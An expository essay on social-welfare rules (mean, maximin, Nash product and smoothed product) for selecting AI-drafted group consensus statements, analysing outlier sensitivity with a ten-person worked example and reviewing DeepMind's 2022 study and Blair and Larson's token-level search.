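# Choosing group statements by the lowest predicted approval: outlier sensitivity and softened egalitarian rules

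## How a group statement is scored by predicted approval

Some AI systems write statements on behalf of groups. Each member gives their opinion on a question, usually a political one, and a large language model (a program trained on a great deal of text to generate more of it) drafts statements the whole group might endorse. The system produces many drafts because they are easy to generate, but asking every member to read them all would take too long. A common solution is to have a second model predict how much each member would approve of each draft, combine those predictions into one score per draft, and show the group the draft with the highest score.

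The formula for combining members' predicted approval scores comes from welfare economics and social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. The choice of formula matters because a few members may hate a draft that most like a great deal. An average lets the majority outweigh those few. Counting only the least satisfied member's score protects them, but it can also let one person determine the result, even someone who wasn't paying attention.

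### From opinions to a score

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind built an early system of this kind, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). They put people in the UK into groups of four or five and asked each person to write a short paragraph in response to a question, such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. A language model used the question and the paragraphs to generate 16 candidate statements. A reward model (a language model with an extra layer, so that it outputs a number instead of text) then took the question, one participant's paragraph and one candidate as input, and estimated how far that participant would agree with that candidate. For a group of five, this produced 80 estimates. A formula combined each candidate's estimates into one score, and the group members then rated the highest-scoring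 candidate on a seven-point scale.

Those ratings are collected after the statement is chosen, so the formula uses predicted approval, which is a model's estimate of how far a participant would endorse a statement, here on a scale from 0 (rejects it outright) to 1 (endorses it fully). Each estimate is based on a paragraph that could be as short as ten words. A reward model is one way to produce the estimate. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, instead represent each participant by a language model prompted with that participant's opinion, and measure how probable the statement is under that model.

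### Mean, minimum, product

Write $u_1, \dots, u_n$ for the predicted approvals that $n$ participants have of one statement.

The mean objective, which economists call utilitarian, chooses the statement with the highest average predicted approval. The minimum objective, also called maximin, egalitarian or Rawlsian, chooses the statement whose lowest predicted approval is highest. The product objective, usually called Nash welfare, multiplies the predicted approvals for each statement and chooses the statement with the largest product. Taking the $n$-th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of people, gives the geometric mean and doesn't change the ranking. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) credits Kaneko and Nakamura with introducing Nash welfare as a rule for societies. When two statements have the same mean, the product favors the one with more even approval. For example, approvals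 of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same mean as 0.9 and 0.1, but their product is 0.25 rather than 0.09.

All three belong to one family, the isoelastic social welfare functions:

$$W_\alpha(u_1,\dots,u_n)=\begin{cases}\left[\dfrac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right]^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}} & \alpha\ge 0,\ \alpha\ne 1\\[2ex] \sqrt[n]{\prod_{i=1}^{n}u_i} & \alpha=1\end{cases}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ is the degree of inequality aversion. At $\alpha=0$ the exponents are 1 and the formula is the plain mean. At $\alpha=1$ it is the geometric mean, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity it approaches the minimum, where only the lowest approval counts. This happens because a slight rise in one person's approval raises the group score in proportion to $u_i^{-\alpha}$. If one person is at 0.80 and another at 0.02, the same small gain counts $40^\alpha$ times as much for the person at 0.02. That factor is 1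 at $\alpha=0$, 40 at $\alpha=1$, and 1,600 at $\alpha=2$.

(Some papers run the parameter the other way. In *Balancing Act* (2024) and *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) the mean sits at 1, the product at 0 and the minimum at minus infinity. Subtracting from 1 converts one convention into the other.)

Bakker and colleagues justify using this family with a result from a textbook by the economist Hervé Moulin, which shows that any welfare function satisfying six conditions belongs to it. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) lists conditions of this sort. Swapping the participants' names must not change the score. If some approvals rise and none fall, the score must rise. People who are equally happy with two statements must not affect the comparison between them. Multiplying everybody's approvals by the same number must not change the ranking. Moving some approval from a high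 scorer to a low scorer, without reversing their order, should count as an improvement. According to *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021), most of the result follows from a theorem of Debreu and Gorman, under which the score must be an increasing function of a sum of powers or logarithms of the individual values.

The mean and the minimum, at the two ends of the family, fit it awkwardly. Moving approval from a high scorer to a low one leaves the mean unchanged. The minimum stays the same when approval rises for everyone except the lowest scorer, so it fails the strict form of the condition about rising approvals, which is surely the least controversial condition on the list.

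### Ten people and three statements

In an invented example, ten participants, P1 to P10, each have a predicted approval for each of three candidate statements. Statement A is a compromise, B is the majority's view, and C is vague.

| | A (compromise) | B (majority's view) | C (vague) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 to P7, each | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| P8 and P9, each | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| P10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
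| Mean | 0.682 | 0.709 | 0.370 |
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

P8 and P9 are a sincere minority who can live with the compromise but dislike the majority's view. Nobody knows whether P10 is careless or sincere.

B wins under the mean objective. Going from A to B, the seven majority members gain 0.15 each, or 1.05 in total, while P8 and P9 lose 0.40 each, or 0.80 in total, which leaves a net gain of 0.25.

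C wins under the minimum objective. P10 has the lowest predicted approval in every column, so the bottom row of the table repeats P10's row, and the other nine people's opinions don't affect the choice. Compared with A, C lowers those nine people's combined approval by 3.2 points and raises P10's by 0.08. Without P10, the minima are 0.60 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.40 for C, so A wins, and P8 and P9 get the protection an egalitarian rule is meant to give them. With P10 included, C wins and their approval drops from 0.60 to 0.40.

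The economist John Harsanyi objected to trades like this in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), his review of *A Theory of Justice*, in which John Rawls judges institutions by how the least advantaged person fares under them. Harsanyi argued that this rule, called maximin, would put the worst-off person's interests ahead of everybody else's, no matter how minor they were or how important the others' were. Rawls had already replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" and is not meant for deciding how a doctor treats patients. Harsanyi thought this a poor defence because his counterexamples work just as well with hundreds of thousands of people.

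Whoever was right in that exchange, the label "Rawlsian" fits group statements only loosely. Five people drafting a paragraph about speed limits are making a very micro decision. And Rawls's worst-off person has the worst position in society, whereas the lowest scorer in the table is only the person who likes a piece of text least, and may be the richest in the group.

### How much one person can move the score

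One-person influence is the most that a group score can change when one participant's approval moves from 1 to 0.

For the mean it is $1/n$. In a group of ten one person can move the score by 0.1, in a group of a thousand by 0.001. For the minimum, the score falls from the lowest approval among the *other* participants to 0. If the others all stand at 1, the fall is a full 1, and adding another million contented people does not reduce it. In the example P10's influence under the minimum is 0.60 on statement A, 0.20 on B and 0.40 on C, against 0.10 on each under the mean. (The product has a related weakness, since one approval of zero makes the whole product zero.)

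A small influence on the score can still decide a close contest. B's mean is only 0.027 above A's, and P10 could make A win by rating it more than 0.25 above B. But P10 could not make C win. Even if P10 rated C at 1 and the rest at 0, C would total 4.60 against 7.05 for B.

The minimum has no such limit. If P10's approvals were 1 for one statement and 0 for the two others, that statement would win, whichever it was. Even B would win, with a minimum of 0.20 set by P8 and P9. Any of the ten people could do the same, as long as nobody else gives the favoured statement a zero. If two people try it for different statements, every minimum is zero and the rule cannot distinguish between the statements.

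In a real system, a reward model predicts the numbers from participants' written opinions, so a participant who wanted the zeros would have to write an opinion fierce enough for the model to predict them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) still counts vulnerability to exaggeration as a weakness of welfare formulas in general. It calls weighing the strength of one person's preference against another's a "questionable" assumption and warns that this may reward people who dramatically overstate their likes and dislikes. The successor system, the Habermas Machine, combines predicted rankings instead. It was tested with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024).

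### What the numbers have to mean

Bakker and colleagues assume, "for simplicity", that preferences are cardinal and comparable between participants. Cardinal means that the size of the difference between scores matters, so going from 0.2 to 0.6 is twice the improvement of going from 0.2 to 0.4. Comparable means that a score of 0.6 represents the same degree of approval for everyone.

The formulas do not all depend on this equally. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) classifies such rules by which changes of measuring scale leave their results unchanged. Shifting one person's zero point does not change the ranking by mean, but it can change the ranking by minimum. Suppose 0.50 is added to all of P10's approvals, so that they become 0.52 for A, 0.54 for B and 0.60 for C. P10 still prefers C to B and B to A by the same margins. Every mean rises by 0.05, so B still has the highest mean.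 The minima, however, become 0.52 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.40 for C, so the winner under the minimum objective switches from C to A. Stretching one person's scale, for example by doubling all of their approvals, can change the winner under the mean or the minimum. It cannot change the winner under the product, because the product doubles for every statement.

This would be a technicality if the reward model reliably got the zero point right, but a statistician who looked at how the model learns would naturally doubt that assumption.

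The participants gave ratings on a seven-point scale, but Bakker and colleagues split the ratings into pairs and trained the model to predict which statement in a pair a person would prefer. Such pairs give information only about the gap between two scores for the same person, so P10 would produce the same pairs with scores of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 as with 0.52, 0.54 and 0.60. The model may still output sensible score levels, but its training does not require it to, and the minimum objective depends on those levels.

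*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, reports a related and stricter result. If each annotator makes only one pairwise comparison, then even in quite restricted models it is impossible to tell from the data which of two responses a more egalitarian objective should prefer. Slightly richer questions, such as asking for the best of three, can make this possible under suitable conditions. The DeepMind participants each rated six statements per question during training, which gives up to 15 pairs, so the impossibility does not carry over directly, but the problem of the missing zero point remains.

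Harsanyi opposed maximin but granted that it has a practical advantage, since it relies less than other rules on detailed comparisons between people's utilities. That is fair for income tax, where everyone can see who is poor, but with predicted approvals it is uncertain whose approval is lowest.

The product also requires the numbers to be positive. Two people at −1 and −1 have a product of +1, so a statement they both hate would appear to have their approval. Blair and Larson face this problem because their basic measure is the logarithm of a probability, which is never above zero. They use that measure for the minimum and the probabilities themselves for the product.

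### Who P10 might be

A predicted approval of 0.02 could belong to very different people.

P10 may be careless. If someone types a dozen words just to reach the next screen, the reward model has almost no information about their views, and its predictions are close to arbitrary. C then beats A under the minimum objective only because one of those predictions happens to be higher than another. Carelessness is not rare among paid participants. Bakker and colleagues classed roughly a third of theirs as unreliable because they rated the same statements too differently the second time.

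Or P10 may be extreme and reject anything the group could plausibly agree on. In that case the low numbers are accurate, but they give little reason to choose C, because P10 rejects C only slightly less than the other statements. Choosing C would give the other nine a statement they like less and still leave P10 dissatisfied.

A dissenter is someone who sincerely objects to a statement that most of the group accepts. If the question is whether to close a street to cars, all three statements favour closing it, and P10 is the one resident who cannot walk to the clinic, then 0.02 may be the most important number in the table. Unlike the extreme participant, this P10 would accept some statement, perhaps one with an exemption for disabled residents. But the minimum objective can only select from the existing drafts, and here it selects C, which contains no exemption and is vague about what P10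 cares about.

The predicted approval may also be wrong. Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or in other languages, and that a reward model may make more errors in predicting the preferences of people from underrepresented groups. P10 could support the compromise but have written a paragraph that the model misinterpreted.

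## The minimum objective in two systems that write consensus statements

Blair and Larson argue for the minimum objective on the grounds that a consensus statement should be agreeable to all parties. A system that writes one should therefore look for the statement that the least satisfied person likes best.

The argument works well when the drafts include one that everybody can accept. Suppose that a predicted approval of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance. A draft's lowest approval is then at least 0.5 if everyone accepts it and below 0.5 if anyone rejects it, so the minimum objective never selects a draft that somebody rejects when a universally accepted one is available. The mean objective can do so. Among P1 to P9 in the running example, everyone accepts statement A, but the mean objective selects B, which P8 and P9 reject, because B has the higher mean (0.783 against 0.756).

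The guarantee no longer holds when P10 is in the group, because P10 rejects all three statements. The minimum objective then selects C, which all ten people reject, over A, which nine accept.

A lot therefore depends on how often a draft exists that everyone accepts. Bakker and colleagues measured something close to this on what they called divisive questions, where group members took different sides on the bare proposal. Their main system produced a candidate that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of those rounds. These groups had at most five members, and unanimity gets harder as groups grow. If each member independently had a 90% chance of accepting the best draft, everyone would accept it 59% of the time in a group of five, 35% in a group of ten, and about 1% in a group of 41. Real opinions aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

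People also disagree about what a consensus is. Bakker and colleagues define it as agreement among a large fraction of a group, so a few members can still object. They warn that someone could misrepresent this minority by presenting the statement as unanimous, which is perhaps the best practical reason to care about the minimum. If a council publishes statement B as the view of its residents, P8, P9 and P10 have a fair complaint despite B's high average.

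### The DeepMind comparison of 2022

The DeepMind system let researchers test whether the formula matters to real readers. Its drafts came from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained further on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. The program used the formula only at the last step, to choose among the 16 drafts, and the researchers had varied the inequality parameter $\alpha$ at random during training, so they could switch formulas without retraining.

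Bakker and colleagues selected candidates by the mean for their main results. In a separate experiment, described in the paper's appendix, the same system selected candidates by the mean, the product and the minimum of predicted ratings, and participants rated the selected statements on the seven-point agreement scale. The researchers then calculated the mean, product and minimum of these actual ratings and compared each pair of selection rules on all three measures, for a total of nine comparisons. If the rules worked as intended, candidates selected by predicted mean would have the highest mean rating, those selected by predicted minimum would have the highest minimum rating, and those selected by predicted product would have the highest product.

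None of the three objectives won on its own measure. In eight of the nine comparisons, the confidence interval included an even split. In the ninth, mean-selected candidates did better than minimum-selected ones on the lowest rating in the group, which is the measure the minimum objective was supposed to improve.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already raises the lowest rating, so the three formulas produce much the same outcome. Their main experiment gives this some support. Mean selection raised both the lowest and the average rating in the group compared with a baseline that sampled a single draft. This is plausible when one model writes all the drafts from the same few paragraphs, since a clearer or more sensible draft probably pleases everybody a little more. The running example was designed to make the formulas disagree, but sixteen drafts from Chinchilla may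 seldom have done so.

The null result can't bear much weight, though, because the experiment was probably small. The paper's other evaluations account for 1,396 of its 1,687 evaluation participants, which would leave about 290 people for this one, or some 65 groups. A modest advantage for the minimum could easily go unnoticed in a sample of that size. The ninth comparison may also be a fluke. With nine independent comparisons and 95% intervals, there is a 37% chance that at least one interval excludes an even split when no real difference exists. (These nine share the same ratings, so the true figure will differ somewhat.)

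If the ninth comparison is not due to chance, the reward model's training may explain it, though this is an inference from the method that the paper does not make. The model learned from pairs of statements, so its training does not fix the overall level of any one participant's scores, and a wrong level can make a satisfied participant look like the least satisfied one. Subtracting 1 from all of P1's scores in the running example gives −0.20 for A, −0.05 for B and −0.60 for C. P1, a satisfied member of the majority, then has the lowest score on every statement, so the minimum objective selects B, the majority's view.

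Chance effects of training may therefore partly determine who counts as worst off. If this were common in the DeepMind groups, minimum selection would often have favoured someone who was not the least satisfied member, while mean selection would still have picked drafts that most people liked. The lowest real rating could then easily have been higher under mean selection.

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison with people rating the generated statements. The nearest work is *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023), which drew 1,000 random groups of four from 100 participants and compared generated statements with the members' own by the lowest predicted approval in the group. A single generated statement beat all four human ones 61.1% of the time, and the best of four generated statements did so 79.0% of the time. If generated and human statements were equally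 good, those figures would be 20% and 50%. But the participants never saw the generated statements, so a model predicted all the approvals. *Intuitions of Compromise* did ask people, but it compared the product with the sum in stylised group decisions.

### When one person is lowest on every draft

The effect that P10 has in the running example follows from a simple fact about the minimum. If participant $k$ has the lowest predicted approval on every candidate $X$, then

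$$\arg\max_X \min_i u_i(X)=\arg\max_X u_k(X)$$

and the system selects $k$'s favourite, however weak the preference. P10 prefers C to A by 0.08, and C would still win if the gap were 0.0001. In effect P10 vetoes every draft but one, without needing to know it or want it.

When somebody dislikes all 16 candidates about equally, the tiny differences that settle the choice may be mostly prediction error. The DeepMind training data makes this more likely. Bakker and colleagues discarded every pair of statements that a participant had rated within one point of each other, because they found the model learned faster and performed better without them. A participant who gave all six statements a 1 or a 2 would therefore have contributed no pairs. So the training data contained no examples of how people rank statements they dislike about equally, and that ranking decides the outcome under the minimum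 objective when P10 is in the group.

Results in the same paper give a rough estimate of how much this harms the rest of the group. If prediction error determines the choice, the system is effectively picking one of its 16 drafts at random from their perspective, as the baseline without a selection step does. On divisive questions, that baseline produced a unanimously acceptable candidate in 31.9% of rounds, compared with 40.8% with selection by the mean. One noisy participant could therefore remove most of the group's benefit from having 16 drafts to choose from. This loss is fairly mild because any of the drafts was a reasonable attempt, but it would be larger if the drafts differed as much as A, B and C do.

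Each person also has influence before any scoring begins, because the model writes its drafts from a prompt containing every opinion. To measure this influence, Bakker and colleagues sometimes silently left out one or two members' opinions. On the seven-point scale, the excluded members' agreement with the resulting statements was 0.47 points lower than the included members', with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 0.73. Including a dissenter's opinion can therefore make the drafts more acceptable to them, but a carelessly written opinion can also alter the drafts, as well as the choice between them. The team excluded unreliable raters from its data, but it identified them by their ratings, after their opinions had already been used to write the statements.

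### Writing for the least satisfied person, one token at a time

No formula can give the resident who cannot walk to the clinic an exemption that nobody drafted. Blair and Larson object to selecting from finished drafts because it gives the drafting model control over which statements are available. Their system applies the minimum objective during the writing itself, token by token. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

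The model that stands in for each participant, prompted with that person's opinion, is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. It gives a probability to each possible next token. Another copy, which has all the opinions in its prompt, proposes a short list of tokens to consider at each step. Blair and Larson call the participants agents and write $\pi_i(s,a)$ for the probability that agent $i$'s model gives to token $a$ after the text $s$. The egalitarian welfare of a complete statement $X$, consisting of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_\ell$, is

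$$\mathrm{EW}(X)=\min_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\beta\log\pi_i(s_{t-1},a_t)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Apart from $\beta$, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that agent $i$'s model would write the whole statement, and the system looks for the statement whose lowest sum is highest.

The paper illustrates this with two agents, one of whom wants solar power and the other nuclear. The statement begins with "We should", and the table gives the probability of each continuation.

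| Continuation | Solar agent | Nuclear agent | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy prioritizing solar | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Both agents' models give "invest in clean energy" a probability of 0.7. Adding "prioritizing solar" cuts the nuclear agent's probability to 0.14, so that statement loses to the diverse portfolio, which would also win under the mean or the product.

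Four continuations are easy to compare, but 50 tokens with two options each give more than a quadrillion possible statements, so Blair and Larson use two shortcuts.

Finite lookahead examines a few tokens at a time. In the main experiment it considers two options for each of the next four tokens, which makes 16 continuations. It computes the lowest agent's total for each of them, finds the best one, adds only the first token of that continuation to the statement, and starts again from there. The purpose is to avoid hedging. A program that looks only one token ahead may find no next word that suits everyone and drift into bland words that commit to nothing. One that looks further can accept a contentious word if a suitable qualification follows. (Read literally, the published pseudocode allows continuations of different lengths, and since each extra token can only lower the total, a single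 token would always score at least as well as anything longer. Presumably the code compares continuations of equal length.)

Beam search tracks several partial statements at once, four in the main experiment. At each step it extends each of them with the possible next tokens, scores each result by how well it satisfies the least satisfied agent, and keeps the best four. At the end it returns the statement with the highest score. After either kind of search, a language model tidies up the ending.

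The paper does not guarantee that either shortcut finds the best statement. Its formal fairness result is for a lottery over statements, which uses the product instead of the minimum.

### Results on perplexity and with a model as judge

To compare methods, Blair and Larson use a measure that they call egalitarian perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_i(X)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log\pi_i(s_{t-1},a_t)\right),\qquad \mathrm{EPPL}(X)=\max_i \mathrm{PPL}_i(X)$$

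Here $L$ is the number of tokens. An agent's perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a perplexity of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of one third per token. Lower perplexity is better, and the measure is the highest perplexity among the agents.

The main experiment used three questions from the Habermas Machine dataset: whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, whether the UK's ties to Europe should be stronger or weaker, and whether it is okay to use animals for food. Four or five people had written opinions on each. Blair and Larson ran every method three times per question. The baselines were the best of four ordinary samples by egalitarian perplexity, a prompted version of the Habermas Machine running on the same Llama model, and the original Habermas Machine's statements from the dataset.

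The appendix adds a tougher test on five other questions with at most four opinions each. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, wrote the statements, and both Gemma and Llama measured perplexity. GPT-4.1 also acted as a judge, reading each participant's opinion and ranking the six methods' statements on that participant's behalf. Each statement's score from the judge is the worst rank it received for any participant.

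| Method | Main experiment, Llama EPPL | Appendix, Gemma EPPL | Appendix, Llama EPPL | Appendix, worst rank out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 2.87 | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Best of 4 (main) or 5 (appendix) | 6.35 | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Best of 10 | – | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Best of 50 | – | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Prompted Habermas Machine | 9.67 | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
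| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 | – | – | – |

In the main experiment, both searches win clearly. Beam search's score of 2.87 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.35 for the worst-off agent, against 0.06 for the original Habermas Machine. But the comparison favours the searches. They use the same model as the experiment's measure and optimise nearly the same quantity, and they examine far more text than a method that draws four samples. The original Habermas Machine's statements came from a fine-tuned Chinchilla, and Llama may assign lower probabilities to another model's prose regardless of its content, as Blair and Larson acknowledge.

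With 50 samples to choose from, ordinary sampling comes first on every appendix measure. Beam search drops from second place to fifth when Llama is used to score the statements that Gemma wrote, which suggests that some of its gain comes from wording that suits one particular model. More searching did not reliably help. Widening the beam from 4 to 8 worsened the Gemma figure from 7.84 to 12.56, which Blair and Larson attribute to short-sighted pruning of partial statements.

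The searches look worse in the judge's results. If four agents ranked six statements at random, the worst rank would average about 5.2, so beam search's 5.07 is close to chance. Lookahead did worse than chance, and in every run at least one simulated participant ranked its statement fifth or sixth. A language model is an imperfect stand-in for the participants, but GPT-4.1 ranked whole statements by how well they fit an opinion, which is closer to approval than the probability of each token is.

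People did not rate these statements. Blair and Larson tested the link to human opinion separately, using 42 people who had written about abortion and rated five statements each. They correlated each person's ratings with the probabilities that a model gave to the statements after reading that person's opinion. The correlation rose as the model read more of the opinion, but they describe it as still somewhat low with the full text. The minimum objective also depends on identifying which of several people likes a statement least, and a correlation within each person does not test whether the model can do that.

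One of the sample statements shows how far probability and approval can diverge. Asked whether we are living in a golden age of democracy, two of the five participants answered yes outright. Beam search had the best perplexity on this question, averaging 3.22 over its three runs, but its first run produced a statement that opens with ["We are not living in a golden age of democracy"](S5). The best of four samples, a method that averaged 8.57, gave a more balanced answer that acknowledged both the freedoms many countries enjoy and the failings of democracies.

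A single word can cause this. Suppose a participant answered yes, and their model gives "not" a probability of 0.05 where a more agreeable word would have had 0.35. In a statement of about 45 tokens, choosing "not" raises the participant's perplexity by only 4%. The word reverses the meaning of the sentence, but it is one token among many, and the predictable prose around it makes up the rest of the score.

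### How an unlikely phrase can sink a statement

The opposite error is also possible, where a phrase that matters little to anyone rules a statement out. This can happen because a log-likelihood has no lower bound, whereas an objection on a scale from 0 to 1 can lower a statement's score only to 0. If one agent's model gives each token in a 40-token statement a probability of 0.3, the total is −48.2 with natural logarithms and $\beta=1$. Replacing one token with an unusual term that this model gives a probability of one in a million lowers the total to −60.8. Later wording can't make up the loss, since every further token adds zero or less.

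Taking logarithms doesn't change which statement is selected, because it preserves the order of the probabilities. The problem arises because the total accumulates small disadvantages over the length of the text. If one agent's model gives each token a probability 10% lower than the other agents' models do, then after 50 tokens that agent's probability for the whole statement is about one two-hundredth of theirs. A participant who writes bluntly, or in non-standard English, might have a model that gives formal prose a slightly lower probability throughout. That could make this person the lowest scorer on every candidate, and the choice would then follow small differences in this person's scores, as it does with P10.

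The perplexity measure divides by the number of tokens, which makes the change look smaller. In the 40-token example, the agent's perplexity rises from 3.3 to 4.6. But the division doesn't change the ranking of statements of equal length, and beam search mostly compares partial statements of equal length. Beam search also applies the minimum after every token, whereas the DeepMind system applied it once. If one agent's model assigns a low probability to a statement's opening, the statement can drop out of the best four before it reaches the qualification that would have made it acceptable.

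A larger group is more likely to contain an outlier. Blair and Larson tested one using opinions from 41 residents of Bowling Green and Warren County in Kentucky, though they ran each method only once and did not report a judge's ranking. Beam search scored 3.29, the best of four samples 6.17 and the prompted Habermas Machine 14.08. Beam search's statement names broad problems such as housing, public transportation and mental health, and calls for a community that welcomes everybody. The Habermas Machine's statement proposes traffic cameras, more arts education and protection for renters. One run proves little, but the pattern fits the mechanism. A concrete proposal contains words to which at least one of the 41 models is likely to assign a low probability, and the minimum objective penalizes a statement even if only one model does so.

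## The product objective and Polis's group-informed consensus

The minimum objective is vulnerable to outliers because it uses only one person's approval. The product objective uses everyone's, and in the running example it is the only one of the three formulas that picks the compromise, A. The geometric means are 0.522 for A, 0.507 for B and 0.348 for C.

However, B would win if P10's predicted approval of A dropped from 0.02 to below 0.0148. A reward model working from one short paragraph is unlikely to be accurate to half a percentage point, so prediction error could easily determine whether the compromise or the majority's view wins. Under the mean objective, the same drop would lower A's score by only 0.0005.

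### Why the last hundredth matters so much

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\prod_{i=1}^{n}u_i=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log u_i$$

Each person contributes the logarithm of their approval to a statement's score, so equal proportional changes in approval have equal effects. A fall from 0.02 to 0.002 lowers the score as much as a fall from 1 to 0.1, although the first is a change of 0.018 and the second a change of 0.9. If one person's approval is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and no amount of support from others can make up for it.

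P10's one-person influence on A's geometric mean is therefore large. The score falls by 0.772 as P10's predicted approval falls from 1 to 0, compared with 0.60 under the minimum and 0.10 under the mean. Most of that fall comes in the last hundredth of the scale. Lowering P10's approval from 1 to 0.01 reduces the score from 0.772 to 0.487, and lowering it from 0.01 to 0 reduces the score from 0.487 to 0. The product is most sensitive near zero, where a small error in the prediction is a large error in proportion.

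P10 could even get C, the vague statement, chosen, which was impossible under the mean. When the other nine people's approvals are multiplied together, the product for A is 288 times that for C, and the product for B is 107 times that for C. C therefore wins if P10's approval of it is more than 288 times their approval of A and more than 107 times their approval of B, for example with approvals of 0.10 for C, 0.0003 for A and 0.0009 for B. A reward model that outputs scores between 0 and 1 may rarely produce such low approvals. They are much more likely when a system measures approval by the probability of a text, as Blair and Larson's does.

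Some designers choose the product because it collapses at zero. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GTALIGN*, train a language-model assistant with a reward of $\sqrt{UL}$, where $U$ is the user's welfare and $L$ the model's. Both are weighted combinations of scores for such things as answer quality and length. If either falls to zero the whole reward is zero, which Zhu and colleagues present as a fairness property, since training can't neglect one side. That seems reasonable for two parties whose scores come from measurable features of an answer. In a group of ten, the same property gives the most power to whoever has the lowest estimate, whether or not the estimate is right. (DeepMind's 2022 test found no measurable advantage for the product.)

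### Uniform hostility and large groups

A low approval doesn't change the product's ranking if the same person's approvals of the other statements are equally low. Suppose P10 has an approval of 0.02 for all three statements. Every product is then divided by 50, so the other nine people determine the ranking and A wins. This property, called scale invariance, means that multiplying all of one person's approvals by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. A participant who rejects everything about equally therefore has almost no effect under the product, whereas under the minimum, the tiny differences between that person's approvals would decide the result.

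Exact zeros need a separate rule, because if P10 has zero for every statement, every product is zero. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) describes the usual rule, which is to find the largest set of people who can all have more than zero at once and maximise the product for them. If P10 has zero for every statement, this rule leaves P10 out and selects A. But if P10 has zero for A and B and 0.10 for C, C wins because it is the only statement with ten non-zero approvals, which gives P10 a full veto.

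Because the product is scale-invariant, its ranking also doesn't reflect how unhappy someone is with the statements overall. P10's approvals of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 affect the ranking just as 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 would. If P10 is the resident who cannot walk to the clinic, the formula treats them as if they fully approved of the vague statement, even though all three are bad for them. Their approvals still influence the choice, but get no extra weight for being low across all three statements.

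A larger group also limits an outlier's influence. Lowering one person's approval from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the geometric mean by 0.40 in a group of five and by 0.955 in a group of 100. The smaller drop affects the choice only if other people have opposing preferences, which they usually do. If one person in a group of five approves of statement Y 100 times as much as statement X, each of the other four would have to approve of X about 3.2 times as much as Y to cancel that out. In a group of 100, each of the other 99 would have to approve of X only 4.8% more than Y.

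If each of P1 to P9 in the running example were replaced by ten people with the same approvals, and there were still only one P10, B would overtake A under the product objective only if P10's approval of A fell below about two in a million. The extra 81 people would change nothing under the minimum objective. But the DeepMind groups had four or five members, so they had little of this protection against a single outlier.

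### Adding a constant to every approval

Fain and colleagues deal with the trouble near zero by adding a constant $\ell$ to each person's utility before multiplying. They call the result smooth Nash welfare. For a statement $X$ it is

$$F(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\bigl(\ell+u_i(X)\bigr)$$

and $\ell=0$ gives back the ordinary product.

With $\ell=0.05$, statement A wins the running example and keeps winning if P10's approval of it falls to 0.002, or even to zero. Each person's factor now lies between 0.05 and 1.05, so no single person can favour one statement over another by a ratio of more than 21. The other nine people favour A over C by a ratio of 179, so P10 cannot make C win. They favour A over B by a ratio of only 2.2, so P10 can still make B win, but even with zero approval of A, P10's approval of B would have to be above 0.058.

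The paper is about choosing several public goods at once, such as which projects a city should fund, and one of its examples shows how unfair the plain product can be. In a version with ten yes-or-no issues and twenty people, the first ten people each care about a different issue and get a utility of 1 if the answer on it is yes. The second ten get 1 from every no and 0.1 from every yes. The plain product selects yes on all ten issues, because a single no would leave somebody with zero. Everybody ends up with a utility of 1, although ten noes would have given the second ten people 10 each.

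Smoothing reverses this. With $\ell=1$, the product for ten yeses is $2^{20}$, about a million, and the product for ten noes is $11^{10}$, about 26 billion. Fain and colleagues argue that ten noes is the fairer outcome, because half the population agrees on it and the other half has no common wish. That view is defensible, but the outcome leaves ten people with nothing, whereas the plain product would have given each of them something.

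When the group must pick one option on each of several issues, a theorem also shows that maximising the smoothed product with $\ell=1$ rules out large complaints from any coalition. Suppose a coalition prefers another outcome, and multiply each member's utility from that outcome by the coalition's share of the population. The result cannot exceed the utility from the chosen outcome by two units or more for every member, where one unit is the most anybody can get from a single issue. When the group picks a single statement, nobody can gain more than one unit in total, so every choice satisfies the theorem and it offers no protection.

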